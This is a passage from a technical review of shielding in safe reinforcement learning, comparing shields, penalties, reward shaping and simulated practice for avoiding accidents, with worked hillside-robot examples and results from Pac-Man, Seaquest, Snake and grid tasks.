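The clearest comparison comes from a small Pac-Man game. The agent earned a reward of 1 for collecting a piece of food and had to complete at least 99 per cent of episodes without being caught by a ghost. The results are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 39.6% | 0.989 |
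| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | 88.3% | 0.925 |
| Backup policy, risks learned directly | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| Backup policy, model learned | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Backup policy, model known | 99.7% | 0.995 |

The penalty and the directly learned risks gave almost the same result. With a known model, the agent was safer and better at the task, so in this game knowing the model seems to have mattered more than the shield.

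Penalties did well on some easier tasks. When an agent had to cross a slippery grid beside lava, the safety rate was 99.8 per cent with either the penalty or the directly learned risks. Penalties did worse on a 15 × 15 grid where the agent kept collecting rewards for 250 steps. Under three safety rules, the safety rates were 88 to 95 per cent with the penalty and about 98 per cent with the learned risks. A larger penalty might have narrowed this gap.

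*RECREG* reports that its agents reached the required safety level in almost all cases. For the agent using directly learned risks, whether this holds depends on which requirement applies. The results tables give the requirement for the 15 × 15 grid as 99 per cent, which the agent met in five of nine tasks. An appendix gives it as 97.5 per cent, which the agent would have met in eight.

In tests on the Atari game Seaquest, a backup policy reduced violations much more when the safety rule was less closely tied to the reward. One rule told the submarine to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen and surface only with a rescued diver. This is also how to play well, so an agent trained only for reward had 5.3 violations per 10,000, close to the 4.4 of an agent with a backup policy. A second rule, to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, has less to do with the score. The agent trained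 only for reward broke it at a rate of 17.9, and the agent with the backup policy at 2.5. An agent with an automatically adjusted penalty had a lower rate, 1.9, but averaged 580 points, compared with 2,700 with the backup policy.

Rewards alone can therefore produce low violation rates, though sometimes with much worse task performance. But the figures for the grids and Pac-Man cover only the end of training, so they don't show how many accidents the agents had earlier in training.

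### The same theorem, two different results

*RECREG* also tested two kinds of potential-based shaping on the 15 × 15 grid. The shaping changed the costs from which the backup policy learned and left the task reward alone. Both potentials depended only on the state of the automaton that tracked the safety rule:

- The first was higher for automaton states closer to a violation, so moving towards a violation had an immediate cost.
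- The second was the number of transitions needed to return to the automaton's initial state, so the agent had a reason to get back there quickly.

The first potential made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. The second made learning more stable, and the agent found the optimal policy. The difference was larger for Q-learning with a penalty, where the first potential led to an extremely cautious policy that earned no reward, while the second improved both safety and reward.

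These results are consistent with the proof that potentials leave the best policy unchanged, because the proof doesn't cover how an agent finds that policy. Two potentials can leave the best policy unchanged and still make the agent behave very differently during training, when the accidents happen. An agent may also stop improving, or run out of training time, before it reaches the best policy.

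The theorem may not apply to the backup policy, because the policy's costs aren't discounted before a violation, while the printed shaping formula includes a discount factor γ. Suppose γ is 0.95 and an automaton state close to a violation has potential 1. Each step the agent spends there changes its cost by 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05. Because later steps aren't discounted, these reductions add up for as long as the agent stays, so it lowers its total cost by waiting close to a violation. If the program follows the printed formula, both potentials have this problem, so it doesn't explain why one worked better.

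In tests reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues found that more frequent rewards made agents learn faster at first but could reduce their final performance. They suggest that, without a shield, such rewards encourage risky exploration.

### Counting accidents under each approach

An experimenter could settle the first question by computing one table of risks and distances from one model and giving it to otherwise identical agents in four forms: a potential, a penalty, simulated practice and a shield. Each agent would get the same number of real training steps and the same amount of tuning. The experimenter would count every real accident from the first episode on and measure the final reward. Some tasks should punish danger and others should reward it, as the hillside task does.

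Two earlier studies came close to this. Jiang and colleagues applied the same advice both as shaping and as a shield, but they measured lost reward, not accidents. Den Hengst and colleagues used one analysis for both the shield and the shaping of their bank chatbot, and shaping alone prevented few of the rule violations. Neither study included simulated practice or a penalty for danger.

### Switching the shield off

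Whether the effect lasts depends partly on what the agent records while the shield is running. Suppose the robot may choose only from the permitted actions. It learns that "long" is worth 0.64, while its estimate for "short" stays at 0. If the designer then removes the shield and stops the learning, the robot keeps taking the long path. If the robot goes on learning, two successful tries of "short" are enough to make it switch.

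If the shield instead replaces "short" with "long", and the robot credits the result to "short", the robot learns to value both actions equally. If it breaks ties at random, it takes the short path in half of its episodes as soon as the shield is gone, and falls in 10 per cent of them.

*RECREG* avoids this tie by giving every blocked action a value of 0. This works if rewards are never negative, as its convergence theorem requires. But in one of its tests, an agent that keeps a media buffer from emptying receives −1 for filling it quickly and 0 otherwise. The best possible value there is 0, so unless the programmers shifted the rewards, the agent would have no incentive to stop proposing blocked actions.

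Carr and colleagues removed a shield during training in six grid tasks where the agent could not observe the full state. The shield therefore tracked every state the agent might be in, and allowed an action only if a safe policy would still exist whatever the agent observed next. The researchers trained agents for 5,000 episodes. They removed the shield from some agents all at once after 1,000 episodes, and for others gradually lowered the probability that it was active from 1 to 0.

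| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode. When the shield was removed suddenly, all the violations during learning occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, at a rate of about 47 per cent. The agents had learned how to reach the goal but little about the actions that the shield used to block.

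Gradual removal worked much better, probably because the agent encountered danger only occasionally and already had a good policy by then. When the shield did not block a dangerous action, the agent could receive a negative reward and learn from it. The method therefore combines a shield with a penalty. On the original hillside, which has no penalty, gradual removal would instead teach the robot to choose "short".

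Gradually removing the shield also works less well for rare dangers. In one of the six tasks, the agent had to evade a moving robot, and the shield blocked some actions that had only a very low probability of leading to a collision. Unshielded agents rarely collided after taking these actions, so an agent whose shield was gradually removed would seldom get the experience it needed to learn to avoid them.

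### Learning behind a projection

Action projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, creates a similar problem for agents whose actions are numbers. Suppose a robot steers with a number between −1 and 1, and values above 0.3 are unsafe. If it proposes 0.5 or 0.9, the projection changes the value to 0.3, and the robot gets the same reward as if it had proposed 0.3. It therefore has no reason to lower its proposal from 0.9. If someone then removed the projection, the robot would steer at 0.9.

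*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two ways of training with a projection. In the first, the projection is part of the environment, so the agent learns the value of the actions it proposes. These values are flat outside the safe range, as in the steering example. In the second, the projection is the last step of the policy, so the agent learns the value of the actions it executes. The update then passes through the projection, which cancels the part that would move an unsafe proposal straight towards the safe range.

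Both arrangements have the same best possible return. Some algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution also make exactly the same updates under both, but algorithms that learn a single action per state can produce different results.

A demonstration with a simulated quadrotor shows the effect on such an algorithm. The researchers fixed one state and updated the proposed action 50 times. Without a projection, the proposed action reached the best action, which was safe. With the projection in the environment, the proposed action settled outside the safe range, and projecting it did not produce the best safe action. With the projection in the policy, the agent did not reach the best safe action either.

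A penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions reduces the problem. If the penalty is the squared distance, proposing 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.36 and proposing 0.5 gives 0.04, so training favours proposals closer to the safe range. When the projection is part of the policy, the designer can add this penalty directly to the policy's training objective, but this only moves proposals to the edge of the safe range. The paper proposes a second value estimate that predicts future penalties and can move proposals further inside.

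In full training on four tasks, the simple version with the projection in the environment did better on three, and several runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge. With the remedies, the policy version did as well or better but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. With a suitable weight, the penalty also reduced how often the projection intervened. This suggests that the agents had come to depend less on the projection, although the main experiments did not test them without it.

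### Keeping a policy safe through later training

Even a policy that is safe without a shield may become unsafe if the agent later trains on another task. Anisimov and colleagues argue that a shield may hide this change, because it keeps blocking unsafe actions that the policy itself no longer avoids.

The SafeAdapt method limits how far later training can change the policy's neural network. It first lists every state with an unsafe action, together with the safe actions there. It then finds a range for each network parameter such that any combination of values within the ranges makes the policy prefer a safe action in every listed state. It checks this by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. After each later update, it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

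Suppose the network scores "long" at 2 and "short" at 1 in s0, and each score is a single adjustable parameter. If each score can change by at most 0.4, "long" stays at or above 1.6 and "short" at or below 1.4, so "long" keeps the higher score whatever the robot learns later. If each can change by up to 0.6, the order could reverse.

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the earlier task. A strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty, and in their tests on Frozen Lake and another grid, agents trained with elastic weight consolidation could lose their safe behaviour. Agents trained with SafeAdapt kept it and earned competitive rewards on the new task.

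The guarantee covers only the policy's preferred action, so random exploration during later training can still be unsafe. The guarantee also applies only to the original task. If the robot moves to another hill where the short path is harmless, it must still prefer the long path at s0, unless its state also indicates which hill it is on.

### Does training with a shield make an agent less safe?

The claim that shields in training can harm safety in operation has two possible meanings. The weaker one is that an agent is less safe without its shield than with it. Carr and colleagues' results support this directly, since violations after learning rose from 0 to 502 when they suddenly removed the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues had warned of this problem, which action aliasing can cause.

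None of these studies shows that an agent is less safe after losing its shield than if it had never had one. Carr and colleagues found that agents whose shield was suddenly removed committed about half as many violations as agents that never had a shield. Anisimov and colleagues present hidden forgetting as a possibility but don't measure it in shielded agents.

The stronger claim could still be true in some tasks. With a penalty of 2 at U, an unshielded robot eventually learns to prefer the long path and never falls once it stops exploring. A robot that trained behind a shield and credited the results of "long" to "short" would fall in 10 per cent of episodes after the shield was removed.

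An experiment on this question should freeze each policy before removing the shield and count accidents before any further learning. The agents that Carr and colleagues studied kept learning after the removal, so the results combine what they learned with the shield and what they learned from later accidents. The experiment should compare agents that never had a shield, shielded agents with and without a penalty for blocked actions, and agents whose shield was removed gradually. All of them could then resume learning without a shield, to test whether any difference lasts.

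## What happens when the model is wrong or missing

The real environment may differ from the model in four ways:

- A transition has the wrong probability.
- The model leaves out a transition that can happen.
- A label is wrong, so the analysis misses a goal or an unsafe state, or treats a harmless state as one.
- The model is too coarse, so one of its states covers several real states that are not equally dangerous.

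An inaccurate model can overstate the danger in an environment or leave out a danger. Jiang and colleagues tested only inaccurate advice that ruled out harmless actions, so their results don't show what happens when the model leaves out a danger.

### A missing transition

Suppose the analyst does not know that the robot can slip, so in the model "short" always leads from s0 to G. State c is still a losing state, but no action in the model leads to it, so the analysis gives "short" a risk of 0.

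The shield then permits "short", and the robot falls one time in five, starting with its first episodes. The shield does not change after these falls, because the program computed it before training. With this error, the shield protects the robot no better than advice does.

The advice is also wrong, because distances that include the short path discourage the first step of the long one. The original reward favours the short path anyway, so this makes little difference in the end.

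A penalty at U still works because the robot receives it whenever it enters U, by any route. With a penalty of 2, the short path actually returns 0.48 and the long path 0.64, so the robot learns to take the long path after enough falls. Adding a penalty to a shield therefore lets the robot learn about dangers that the shield misses. But the designer can't use this model to choose the size of the penalty, because the robot never falls in the model and even a penalty of 0 seems sufficient.

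The robot learns nothing about the slope by practicing in a simulator built from this model, because the simulated robot never slips. Ji and Filieri's program would do better because it builds its map from real steps, so it would add the missing transition after the robot's first slide.

### Wrong probabilities

Errors in the probabilities affect a shield with a risk limit but not an absolute shield. If the limit is 0.1 and the model gives the chance of slipping as 0.05 when the true chance is 0.2, the shield permits "short". If the model gives 0.2 and the true chance is 0.05, the shield blocks a path that the designer would have accepted.

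With a penalty, overestimating the danger can lead to more falls. A designer who believes that the robot slips on one crossing in five will find that a penalty of 2 at U keeps it on the long path. If the robot really slips on one crossing in ten, the short path returns 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.74. This is more than the long path's 0.64, so the robot takes the short path and falls on 10 per cent of its crossings.

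Practice in a simulator can also teach the robot to underestimate danger. If the simulated robot slips on only 5 per cent of crossings, the short path returns 0.87 with the same penalty. The robot learns to take that path and has to fall on the real hillside to unlearn it. Under the first view, wrong probabilities only make the robot's first guess worse.

### Wrong labels

If U lacks the label "unsafe", all four methods fail. The shield permits everything, the penalty tied to the label is never applied, the search for counterexamples finds nothing, and the potential does not discourage unsafe behavior.

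The opposite mistake, labeling a safe state unsafe, can be just as harmful. Suppose someone labels s2 unsafe by accident. State s1 then becomes a losing state, and since c is one too, s0 has no permitted action. The analyst would conclude that no robot can cross the hill safely. A penalty of 2 for entering any state labeled unsafe lowers the return of the long path to 0.64 − 1.6 = −0.96, while the short path returns 0.48. The penalty therefore leads the robot to take the short path, where it falls.

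A wrong goal label temporarily misleads a robot that follows a distance potential. If the designer instead derives the whole reward from a formula, as Hasanbeig and colleagues do, a wrong label puts the reward in the wrong place, and the robot learns the wrong task.

### A model that is too coarse

Suppose s2 and c lie close together on the map, and the model merges them into one state. Because this merged state can lead to U, a cautious analysis removes it, then s1, then s0, leaving only G in the winning region.

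An analysis that uses averages gives a worse result. If half the recorded visits to the merged state were at s2 and half at c, the merged state has a risk of 0.5. The long path always passes through it, so "long" also gets a risk of 0.5. The short path leads there only one time in five, so "short" gets 0.1. A shield with a limit of 0.1 then blocks the safe path and permits the dangerous one. The average is misleading because what happens next depends on how the robot entered the merged state, which the model does not record.

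A penalty of 1 for entering the merged state also favours the short path, which returns 0.6, compared with −0.16 for the long one. Simulated practice has the same weakness. For example, Ji and Filieri's boxes can hide narrow safe gaps. An agent with potential-based advice can still learn the difference if it observes the real state.

Some simplifications do no harm because the states they merge differ only in ways that don't affect safety. For example, Goodall and colleagues describe a version of Pac-Man with coins, in which the safety analysis can leave out the coins because they don't affect whether the ghost catches Pac-Man.

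### Assuming the worst

One remedy for missing transitions is to include every transition that might happen. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents a system called REVEL that does this. Its worst-case model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and this set must contain every next state that can really occur.

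In REVEL, a neural network proposes each action, and a monitor checks whether every possible next state lies in a set from which a simpler backup policy is provably safe. If so, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. During training, REVEL repeatedly replaces the backup policy with a new one that imitates the network more closely and is also provably safe. This makes the shield less restrictive, although the model of the environment stays fixed.

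Anderson and colleagues built the models for their ten control tasks by hand. They enclosed any curve in the physics, such as a sine, between straight lines above and below. They compared REVEL with two methods that don't prove safety, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG) with a penalty for violations, and Constrained Policy Optimization. Each violated the safety requirement in eight of the ten tasks. The highest averages per training run were 4,956 violations for DDPG in a car-racing task and 9,906 for Constrained Policy Optimization with a pendulum. In four tasks, REVEL also performed better than a version with a fixed shield.

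These experiments show the value of a correct worst-case model but do not test an incorrect one. Anderson and colleagues call the fixed model a limitation and warn that users who describe the environment badly may feel safe when they are not.

Assuming the worst also has drawbacks. An analyst who suspects that the robot could slip can add the transition from s0 to c, and the shield will then block "short". If the robot never slips, blocking "short" lowers its return from 1 to 0.64. If the analyst also adds a possible slip on the long path, the shield permits no action at s0.

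### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a method that keeps several models when the designer can't tell which is right. Each model comes with a proof that certain actions are safe in it, and the agent takes only actions that are safe in every remaining model. After each step, the program drops any model that is inconsistent with what just happened, so the agent gradually has more actions to choose from.

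Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state if the original set of models contains an accurate one. They also describe a version that prefers actions likely to expose a wrong model. This version eventually eliminates every wrong model if, in each state, some action is safe in all the models and would expose the wrong one.

One test of the method used adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the one in front. An unknown factor that changed between episodes multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 episodes, the method had no crashes and collected more reward than an earlier method that relied on a single model, which had 204 crashes. The task suits the method because harmless changes of speed reveal the unknown factor.

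In the hillside example, suppose the designer keeps one model in which "short" can lead to c and another in which it can't. The robot isn't allowed to take "short", because that action is unsafe in one of the models. The robot could tell the models apart only by sliding onto the slope, so it keeps both and stays on the long path forever.

If the set contains only the model without the slip, the robot takes "short" and eventually slides. The program then drops that model, which leaves the set empty. The published algorithm permits every action when the set is empty, so the robot loses its protection just when the slide has shown that the environment differs from the model.

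### Bounds that tighten with experience

The set of possible models can also be infinite. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write the unknown quantities into the model as symbols and give the shield upper and lower bounds on them. An expert proves once, before training, that the shield is safe whenever the bounds are correct. As measurements tighten the bounds during operation, the shield permits more actions.

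In one example, a train must stop before a certain point on the track. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The strongest braking command is −B, so the shield can count on a braking rate of only

(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and B is 1 m/s². If θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 m/s² and the train needs 500 metres to stop. If measurements then show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, the distance falls to 235 metres, so the shield can let the train brake much later.

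The program estimates θ by comparing the measured accelerations for two different commands, so it cannot estimate θ if the train always receives the same command. The method also requires that tightening the bounds on θ never makes a safe state unsafe, because the train might already be in that state.

Because the measurements are noisy, a bound can be wrong, so the guarantee has some probability of failing. Feng and colleagues treat this probability as a "safety budget" and let the agent learn how to allocate it. The guarantee also depends on the form of the model, which treats θ as constant. If wet leaves changed θ halfway through a journey, the program would combine measurements of two different values, and its bounds could be wrong.

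### Estimating the probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows every possible transition but none of the probabilities. The program counts how often each transition happens, computes a range for each probability, and builds a new shield from these ranges every 1,000 episodes.

A cautious shield assumes the highest risk in the range, while an optimistic shield assumes the lowest. If an action's risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the cautious shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield permits it.

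A cautious shield can keep the agent on a mediocre route. In a simulated aircraft that had to avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. This narrowed the ranges for that route, so it looked safer than routes with little data. The shield then forced the agent to stay on it, even though a safer route might have existed. The resulting policies were unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the shield's limit of 5 per cent. An optimistic shield lets the agent explore other routes until experience shows that they are dangerous.

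Suppose the limit on the hillside is 5 per cent and the robot really slips on only 2 per cent of its short crossings. A shield with the true probability would permit "short". By Hoeffding's inequality, which one of the paper's estimators uses, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range falls to 5 per cent only after about 2,050 short crossings, but the cautious shield blocks the crossings that would provide this evidence.

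If the robot instead slips on 20 per cent of crossings, an optimistic shield permits "short" until the lower end of the range rises above 5 per cent. This takes about 82 crossings and 16 falls. If the program updates the shield only every 1,000 episodes, the robot could fall about 200 times before the update.

The paper's agents escape the trap by ignoring the shield when they explore. At each step, the agent has a 0.05 probability of taking a random action from the full list, including blocked ones. When agents could take only permitted actions, they failed to find better routes in two of the five environments. The default method therefore deliberately allows some blocked actions during training, with the expectation that some will cause accidents.

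Even so, the learned shields made the final policies much safer. In one environment, the agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. Without a shield, 99.2 per cent of episodes were unsafe. The cautious learned shield reduced this to 3.9 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent for a shield that used the true probabilities. However, the average reward was 8.27 with the learned shield, compared with 19.86 with the shield that used the true probabilities.

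More frequent updates had mixed effects. In a task where an ant had to walk around a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the average reward from 5.27 to −10.74. In a task with several goals and holes, the same change raised the reward from 57.05 to 78.71.

### Obstacles the robot has not seen

Sometimes a robot has a model of its own movement but not of which places are unsafe. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that detects obstacles only when it gets close. The shield treats everything outside the robot's view as unsafe, so it allows only moves that leave the robot able to stay within the area it has seen to be clear.

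Before the robot sets off, a program computes a separate shield for each possible obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. This may leave a state with no actions, for example if one shield permits only left and another only right. The program removes such states, then any actions that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has an action. If the robot's current state has been removed, the robot keeps using the previous shield.

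In the experiments, the robot never hit an obstacle. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move and that the robot's view is accurate, so it covers missing labels but not wrong ones.

### Noisy labels

Sensor errors matter most when an automaton records the history of an episode, because one wrong reading can put the automaton in the wrong state for every later step. If a sensor reported the checkpoint on the hillside when the robot had not passed it, a shield would let the robot enter G and break the rule.

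*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for reward machines, which are automata that read labels and give out rewards. In one task, an agent has to collect coffee and take it to an office on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. If the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, the probability that a report of coffee is correct is only 65 per cent, because so few cells have coffee.

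Their method, Prob-IRM, therefore gives each state of the reward machine a probability instead of assuming that a particular one is correct, and weights the potential by these probabilities. If the agent is 65 per cent likely to have the coffee, it receives most but not all of the extra reward for having it.

The agent also has to learn the reward machine. The program turns each noisy record into several possible histories, then looks for a simple machine that explains most of them. The program can leave unlikely histories unexplained, so a few sensor errors don't make it learn a wrong rule.

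In the main tests, the sensor for the first required object was right 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time. Prob-IRM learned to deliver coffee about as reliably as an agent with a correct, hand-written machine, though more slowly. An earlier method that ignored noise did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. When the agent had to visit several places in order and the sensors were 80 per cent accurate, Prob-IRM could handle three places, had some difficulty with four and did very badly with five. Error-free records become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

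When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the hand-written machine did worse than the learned one, even though it was correct. At every step, the sensors had a small probability of falsely reporting both coffee and office, and over a long episode these probabilities added up until the program ended the episode too early. The learned machine was slower to mark the task as complete.

Repeated readings also make the agent overconfident. If it stays in one cell and gets the same report three times, its estimate rises from 65 to 96 per cent, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues found that this had little effect in their experiments, but it could matter more for a shield, where overconfidence can lead to an accident.

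They assume that the agent always knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded or failed, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of wrong labels for unsafe states. A robot that could not tell whether it had fallen would face a harder problem.

### Why zero accidents require knowledge

As in the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent without prior knowledge can only guess which action is dangerous, so no learning algorithm can guarantee zero accidents. Suppose two hillsides look the same from s0, but "short" leads to a slope with probability 0.2 on the first, and "long" does with the same probability on the second. If the robot chooses "short" with probability q on its first attempt, it falls with probability 0.2q on the first hillside and 0.2(1 − q) on the second. At least one of these probabilities is 0.1 or more, whatever q is.

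A robot that could wait at s0 would avoid both falls, but only if it knew in advance that waiting was safe. It would also never find out which path to take.

To guarantee zero accidents, the designer needs correct labels for the unsafe states, a model that includes every possible transition, and a starting state in the winning region. If any of these is missing, the designer can make only weaker guarantees.

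REVEL guarantees safety if its worst-case model is broad enough to cover the environment's real behavior, and the method of Fulton and Platzer does so if its set of models contains an accurate one. The agent can't confirm either condition from experience, because a transition it has never seen may still be possible.

Another approach is to promise safety with high probability. Goodall and colleagues define a set of states from which some policy keeps the chance of a violation below a chosen limit. When the probabilities are estimated from data, the chance that the estimates are wrong adds to that limit. If the estimated ranges are right with 95 per cent confidence, and the shield keeps the risk below 5 per cent whenever they are right, the designer can promise only that the total risk is below about 10 per cent. Collecting the data may also have caused accidents, as it did for the *RECREG*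 agents that had to learn their risks.

The weakest option is to aim for few accidents without guaranteeing a maximum number. Goodall and colleagues describe shields for agents that learn a neural network model of the environment, known as a world model. Before each action, the shield simulates many possible futures in the world model and lets the agent proceed if enough of them are safe. Otherwise, a backup policy chooses the action. This can work in environments without a formal description, but the safety estimate is least reliable for dangers that the agent has never encountered.

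## How large a system can be analysed

A correct model doesn't help if its analysis never finishes. A program can analyse the hillside's six states instantly, but a realistic model may have more states than a computer can store.

### Why the number of states multiplies

Suppose a second robot crosses the same hill. Each robot can be in any of six states, and the analysis has to cover every combination, so the model has 6 × 6 = 36 states. With ten robots it has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

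The count rises faster on a larger map. A robot on a 20 × 20 grid has 400 possible positions, and so does every moving obstacle.

| What the model includes | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Robot | 400 |
| Robot and one moving obstacle | 160,000 |
| Robot and two moving obstacles | 64 million |
| Robot and three moving obstacles | 25.6 billion |
| The same, with a battery that has 100 charge levels | 2.56 trillion |

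An automaton that records history multiplies the count again. The checkpoint rule's automaton has three states, so it would triple every figure in the table. The bank's chatbot had 136 yes-or-no variables, which allow about 9 × 10⁴⁰ combinations, too many for any program to list.

Könighofer and colleagues write in their 2025 review that the best shielding methods can handle environments with "billions of states", but that real applications may need far more. The model that the program analyses can be much smaller than the environment.

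### Which results cost the most

With three moving obstacles and four possible moves, a complete table has about 102 billion entries. A yes or no takes one bit, so a table of permitted actions needs about 13 gigabytes. A table of risks, at the usual 64 bits per number, needs about 820 gigabytes.

Probabilities also take longer to compute. A program can find the losing states and the distances to the goal in time proportional to the size of the model. Computing the risk within 20 steps takes 20 passes through the model, and computing a risk with no step limit can take thousands, as in the ridge example. Where exact risks are impractical to compute, the review recommends upper bounds, which at worst make the shield block harmless actions.

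System size affects a shield more than the other uses of the analysis, because a shield needs an answer for every state the agent might enter. A potential can be 0 where no distance has been computed. A penalty at U needs only a label, although it must be larger if the analysis has not found the losing states that come before U. Simulated practice doesn't need a complete table either. The number of runs needed to estimate a policy's risk depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of states.

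### Leaving out what does not affect safety

The review gives the example of a delivery drone, whose shield can ignore the temperature and even the destination, but a model used to compute the distance to the goal has to include the destination. If Pac-Man has to collect 50 dots, the safety model can ignore them all, whereas computing the exact distance to finishing the game requires keeping track of which dots are left. This multiplies the number of states by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so in a task like this it is much easier to compute which states are dangerous than how far away the goal is.

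Designers can also analyse moving objects one at a time. Jansen and colleagues computed their shield for a single opponent and combined the results when there were several. On the 20 × 20 grid, four tables of 160,000 states each replace a single model of about 10¹³ states. However, separate tables can miss a trap, such as two ghosts closing in on Pac-Man from both ends of a corridor.

### Analysing a few steps ahead

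An agent visits only a small part of a large model, so a shield can leave each calculation until the agent needs it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A snake can turn only at crossings, so the shield can analyse the next crossing while the snake travels along a corridor. The shield builds a model of the states that both snakes could reach within a set number of steps after that crossing. It then computes the lowest probability of a collision for each exit and blocks the exits that are too risky. If the other snake turns in the meantime, the shield can update the result.

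The size of this small model grows at most in proportion to

h × lᵃ × lᵇ

where h is the number of steps ahead, l is the length of the snakes, and a and b are the numbers of crossings that each snake can reach. For h = 15, l = 10 and three crossings each, this comes to 15 million. A third snake with three crossings would multiply it by another 1,000.

Every calculation that looked up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below one second and the slowest took about three. Jansen and colleagues had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar problem, looking only ten steps ahead. That shield covered every state, though, and the agent could reuse it without further calculation. An agent that makes 100,000 decisions in training and waits half a second for each would wait about 14 hours in total.

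The method has no guaranteed maximum time, so the agent must be able to wait safely if the answer is late. It is unsuitable for an agent that has to decide at every step, because there is no time between decisions and the otherwise small models become large. The time also grows exponentially with the number of steps the method looks ahead, and averaged more than ten seconds for close to 30 steps.

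The Snake experiments also provide evidence missing from the studies of shield removal. The researchers trained agents with and without a shield, then ran each finished policy for 1,000 games. The table shows the results for agents rewarded for winning by any means, including cutting off the other snake.

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
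| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

Agents that had trained with a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one, and in most experiments they also had more collisions. This supports the stronger claim that training with a shield can leave an agent less safe than training without one. A penalty of 100 for every blocked action narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this penalty is harder to learn from because it punishes an action that might cause a collision later, not the collision itself.

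### Checking the trained network first

If a shield has to stay on after training, it continues to take up computing time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this time by identifying where the trained network is already safe. In one of their tasks, Particle World, an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a formal verifier found that each of them would choose an unsafe action for some inputs. A shield prevented collisions but multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

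Their method works as follows:

1. A program divides the network's possible inputs into regions. It uses random samples to estimate which regions contain no unsafe decisions.
2. The verifier Marabou checks each region that looks safe and reclassifies it if it finds an unsafe decision.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
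4. While the agent runs, the shield checks its actions only in the merged regions.

The researchers also tried to simplify the description of these regions with logical formulas, but this slowed the check slightly, so they left it out of the main results.

| Task | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, shield on where needed | Share of steps with the shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 29–45% |
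| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 1–62% |

The times are relative to an agent with no shield. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way with local sensors, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check to save time, so their result is based on sampling and gives only a statistical assurance. In Particle World, the formal check took about two hours per network. Each check applies to one fixed network, and every training update produces a new one, so the method suits a finished policy better than an agent that is still learning.

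Exact analysis of a network generally takes a lot of computing time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods for finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. For one network from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. Three approximate methods took between 0.3 and 12.8 seconds and found about 90 per cent of the unsafe inputs. A designer who used the shield only for the inputs found by an approximate method would leave about a tenth of the unsafe inputs unprotected. Corsi and colleagues avoid this by switching the shield off only where the check has found the network safe.

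Most of these tools examine one decision at a time, so on the hillside they would help only after someone had worked out that "short" is unsafe. According to Marzari and colleagues, methods that follow a policy over many steps are quickly limited by the growth in the number of states and lack standard benchmarks.

### What the 2026 tools make easier

Until recently, using a shield took a lot of programming, because the shield program Tempest produced a table and users had to write their own code to connect it to a learning agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection through Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk limit, and the library adds the shield to the environment in a few lines of code.

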